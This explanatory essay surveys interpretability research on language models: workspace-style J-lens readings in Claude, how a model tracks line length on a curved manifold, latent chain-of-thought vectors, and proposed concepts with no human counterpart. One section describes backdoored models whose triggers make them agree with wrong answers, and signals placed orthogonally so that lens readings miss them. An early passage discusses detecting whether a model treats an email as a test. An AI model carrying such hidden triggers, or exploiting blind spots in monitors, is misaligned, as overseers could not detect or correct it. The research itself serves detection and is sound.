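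One of the added experiments adapts a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implies France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked it to name either the implied country or a different one, and removed the J-lens vector for France at different depths. Removing the vector in the later layers of the workspace made Claude less likely to answer "France" under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's answers when asked for the implied country, but it answered "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one.

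The result for earlier layers is hard to explain if the vector only pushes the model towards a word, because removing it should then have made the word easier to avoid. The model apparently needs the concept in the J-space to avoid it. This supports the comparison better than the list of shared properties does, because the experiment came from the theory and could have counted against it.

A second experiment tested whether the J-space helps link items across a delay. The first word of each sequence determined the last, so a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction when there was a gap but not when the two words were adjacent. Similarly, people seem to need conscious access to learn that one event predicts another if a second or two separates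 them.

In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims that can be confused when people use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, for instance because they all interact with the same mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream has the structure the theory describes, with specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcasting to every module, and current contents that influence what enters next. They find strong evidence for the first claim but want more before accepting that the representations form a unified structure. They don't require every detail of the theory to hold, since it is contested even as an account of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and Butlin and colleagues remain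 highly uncertain about it.

If the J-lens shows "fake" while a model processes an email, the reading is useful even under the weakest claim, that such directions tend to influence what the model outputs and infers. Drawing a conclusion from an empty reading requires the stronger claims. The absence of "fake" would show that the model was not reasoning about a test only if everything available for flexible reasoning passed through one workspace and the J-lens captured all of it.

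## Content that a reading in words can miss

A lens can miss information that the model is using. For example, the J-lens missed the line length when Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at a fixed width. A length such as "forty characters" is easy to put into words, so the problem in that case is the form in which the model represents it. Other information is harder to put into words, and models may even use concepts that people don't have.

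### A count on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. The model receives only tokens. To determine whether the next word fits, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the word's length.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the activations. After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance among them.

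The model uses this curve. Removing the part of the activation that contains it made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. On a line that had reached 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in the six dimensions only, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

A toy version shows what a curve can do that a ruler can't. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the model stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as plain numbers, the product would be 2,250 for 45 characters on a 50-character line and 2,700 for 45 characters on a 60-character line, so the score would be higher on the line with more room left. Now put each number on a circle, two degrees per character, and let an attention head rotate the counts by ten degrees:

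$$\text{score}(i,k) = \cos(2i + 10 - 2k)$$

The score is 1 for 45 characters on a 50-character line, 0.94 for 45 on a 60-character line, and 0.64 for 20 on a 50-character line. It peaks when five characters remain, whatever the line width. Haiku has attention heads that align its two curves in this way. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. On the toy circle, neighbouring counts would be almost identical, and the extra dimensions keep them apart.

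A reading of "forty" loses little precision here, because probes that had to pick the exact count were typically off by about five characters at that depth. But it loses the curve that makes the comparison possible. No reading of a single activation could show the curve, because it is a relation among the activations for many counts. Labels for individual features have the same problem. In Haiku, one feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65, and only their combination gives a position. A replication on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that automatic labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

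People can still describe the curve. Gurnee and colleagues did, but they needed diagrams and algebra, and they knew which quantity to look for. Their first attempts with probes and patching made little progress because they were looking for quantities the model didn't store cleanly, as with the black and white discs in Othello.

### A trigger the model may not be able to name

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the trigger comes first. With the trigger, it follows the wrong suggestion almost every time. Without the trigger, it is right about 88% of the time, the same as a model without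 the backdoor, so ordinary use would not reveal the trigger phrase.

The trigger is made of words, so a sentence could convey it, but the information may not be in the activations anyone reads. The rule is in the weights, and if it has an effect only when the phrase appears, activations from ordinary conversations may contain no trace of it, in which case no verbalizer could find it there. The paper's title suggests also looking at the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights.

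Asking the model may not help either. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) defines backdoor self-awareness as a model's ability to state its own trigger correctly when the prompt doesn't contain it, and treats this ability as something to develop. If training can produce it, the inability to report a trigger is a limitation of particular models that can be overcome.

Once the trigger is present, its effects are in the activations, but a reading can still miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens that makes it switch from English to French. In the middle of the network, the trigger's signal $s$ runs at right angles to the direction $f$ that normally marks French. For an activation $h$,

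$$f^\top(h + s) = f^\top h + f^\top s = f^\top h$$

so a tool that measures French along $f$ gives the same reading with the signal as without it, although the model is about to write French.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study language-switching triggers in the same family of models. Single features often distinguished trigger prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but how well a feature did this poorly predicted whether it caused the switch. The paper also concludes that the triggers take over the model's existing language components. The two accounts are compatible if the trigger signal travels separately and reaches the model's usual components for French only near the end of the computation.

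This evidence comes from planted triggers, and in Gaperon the researchers knew the trigger beforehand. It shows that a signal can affect behaviour without appearing where a reader would look for its meaning, but not how often models learn such rules from ordinary training.

### Reasoning in vectors

When a model writes out a chain of thought, each token limits what passes from one step to the next. GPT-2 Small chooses among about 50,000 tokens, for example, whereas its activations have 768 numbers each. Latent reasoning models skip the token. In Coconut, the final-layer vector at one position becomes the input at the next:

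$$x_{t+1} = h_{\text{final},t}$$

This vector replaces a token's starting vector. CODI, a related design, first passes the vector through a small trained network. Both designs produce a fixed number of these latent vectors, often six, and then write the answer in ordinary text.

Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions in different ways. Coconut starts from a model that writes out its steps and replaces them with latent vectors, one step at a time. CODI trains a teacher that writes out the steps and a student that uses latent vectors instead, and it trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this as encouraging the student's latent vectors to take on the teacher's stepwise structure.

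That structure is partly readable. In late 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to a CODI model on three-step arithmetic problems (*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*). They found that the model stored the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that CODI alternates between storing numbers on even steps and computing with them on odd steps. The two findings agree if *Scratchpad Thinking* numbers the steps from zero.

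Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ran a larger study of Coconut and CODI, using versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. They first tested whether the models needed their latent vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, stopping the latent reasoning before it began almost never changed the answer. Models trained on the same data but made to answer immediately did about as well. This counts against earlier claims that the latent vectors carry out a parallel search through the puzzle, and means there may be no reasoning in them to read.

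The models did need their latent vectors for arithmetic. One problem asks how long someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. The lens ranked 30 first on one of Coconut's latent vectors, 40 on a later one, and their sum, 70, on the last. To check for this pattern across many problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens at each latent vector for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the result that depends on it.

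| What the search covered | Complete solution found (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, Coconut on GPT-2 | 93 |
| Correct answers, the other three models | 65–71 |
| The same three, if every number must be in the latent vectors | 8–17 |
| Incorrect answers, all four models | 24–36 |
| Solutions to other problems, best of five | 2–8 |

The rows differ in whether the search could take starting numbers from the question, except in the last two groups, where it always could. The lens usually showed the results of steps, but in three of the four models it mostly didn't show the numbers that went into them. In all four models, it rarely showed whether the model was adding or multiplying, so a reader who sees 30, 40 and 70 has to work out the steps from the question.

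Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover solutions without knowing them in advance. They guessed which step had produced a number, changed one of that step's inputs in the question, and checked whether the reading changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if each had to pass all three. They don't claim that the models use these solutions, because the checks change the question and not the latent vectors.

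Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did intervene on the latent vectors. They trained a small CODI model on sequences in which each step multiplies the running value by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 7, 6 and 9, the running value goes from 7 to 43, then to 38, so 43 is the intermediate result.

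| Task | Intermediate results the tools could read |
|---|---|
| Two steps, modulus 50 | The only one |
| Three steps, modulus 50 | Both |
| Four or more steps, modulus 50 | The last one or two |
| Many steps, modulus 41 | None |

On two-step problems, the lens could read the intermediate result at all six latent vectors. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and restored activations from a correct run one position at a time. Only restoring positions around the start of the latent reasoning recovered the right answer, although the intermediate result was readable at later positions too.

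The modulus matters because some multiplications destroy information. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders modulo 50, so most of the earlier history no longer affects the result and a model can use just the last few values. Modulo 41, which is prime, every step preserves the whole history. But the model's accuracy also fell sharply with prime moduli, so the missing values there are a sign that it failed to learn the task, not that it solved it in a form the tools couldn't read.

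Other studies disagree about how much information latent vectors contain. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's latent vectors serve mainly as placeholders, since disturbing them has little effect. However, one would expect little effect on tasks that don't need the vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a trained linear map can reconstruct written reasoning steps from latent vectors with high fidelity, a result that needs the same controls as a probe's. It extends its tests to models with up to 8 billion parameters.

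The good results may depend on how the models were trained. Coconut and CODI learned from solutions that people can read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without written steps to imitate.

### Concepts without a human counterpart

In all these cases, someone who found the content could say what it was. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Their argument has six steps:

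1. At any layer, a model's state is one point among all its possible states. Any set of states defines a distinction, between the states inside it and those outside.
2. A description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols, so one could number all possible descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. If there are infinitely many states, there are too many sets of states to number in this way. This is Cantor's theorem.
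4. Some distinctions therefore have no finite description.
5. A model represents only the distinctions it tracks reliably and uses. Training selects them because they help with prediction, and nothing requires each one to match a human concept.
6. A model may therefore use distinctions that people have no concept for.

The first four steps give little support to the conclusion. A real network stores numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ possible distinctions. Any distinction can be described by listing its states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that for real networks the gap is one of length, because such a list could be far too long to write. But a model's weights compute the distinctions it uses, so the weights already amount to a description of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that description takes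 up 16 gigabytes, which is long but fits on a disk.

A description as long as 16 gigabytes of weights would not count as a concept, so the question is whether a description short enough to understand exists. The counting argument can't show whether one does, and the case rests on step 5. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is an empirical question. They add that it is weak evidence that known representations look familiar, because researchers mostly search for concepts they can already name. People often judge even features found without labels by whether they can name them.

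A long enough description might approximate any concept, but how closely it does so can be measured. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "A broken expectation" comes close to describing it. To test that description, one could give it to a person, ask which new texts should activate the feature, and compare the answers with the activations. Suppose they agree on 90% of texts. The other 10% may be noise, or the feature may track something the description leaves out. If the model's behaviour on those texts follows the feature and not the description, the description has missed something the model uses. If a longer description closes the gap, people have learned a new concept.

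*Xeno-Interpretability* gives only hypothetical examples, and it acknowledges that one of them can be fully described: a feature that makes distant words share a spelling pattern. The paper proposes three tests for a real candidate: researchers can find the structure repeatedly, changing it affects the model, and attempts to describe it stay weak or unstable. The last test can't distinguish an alien concept from an ordinary one that the labelling tool describes poorly. For example, counting features in open models could pass all three tests under automatic labelling, even though they track the number of characters in a line.

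### Altering what the description leaves out

A natural language autoencoder gives a way to look for such gaps without guessing what is in them. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated left 20 to 40% of the variance out of the rebuilt activations. If $R(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from description $z$, the remainder is

$$r = h - R(z)$$

We can't infer much about the remainder's importance from its size, as the swaps with small J-space components showed. It could be mostly noise or contain the exact position on a curve.

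To find out, one could keep the described part and replace the remainder with one from another text:

$$h' = R(z) + r_{\text{other}}$$

The description "the line is about forty characters long" fits both an activation at 36 characters and one at 44. Each activation has a remainder, which is the part missing from the activation rebuilt from the description. If swapping the two remainders changes where the model breaks the line, and random vectors of the same size don't, the model was using something that the rebuilt activation lacked. The description may still have been adequate, because the reconstructor could have failed to use it. Repeating the test with longer descriptions and a better reconstructor would show whether the effect shrinks.
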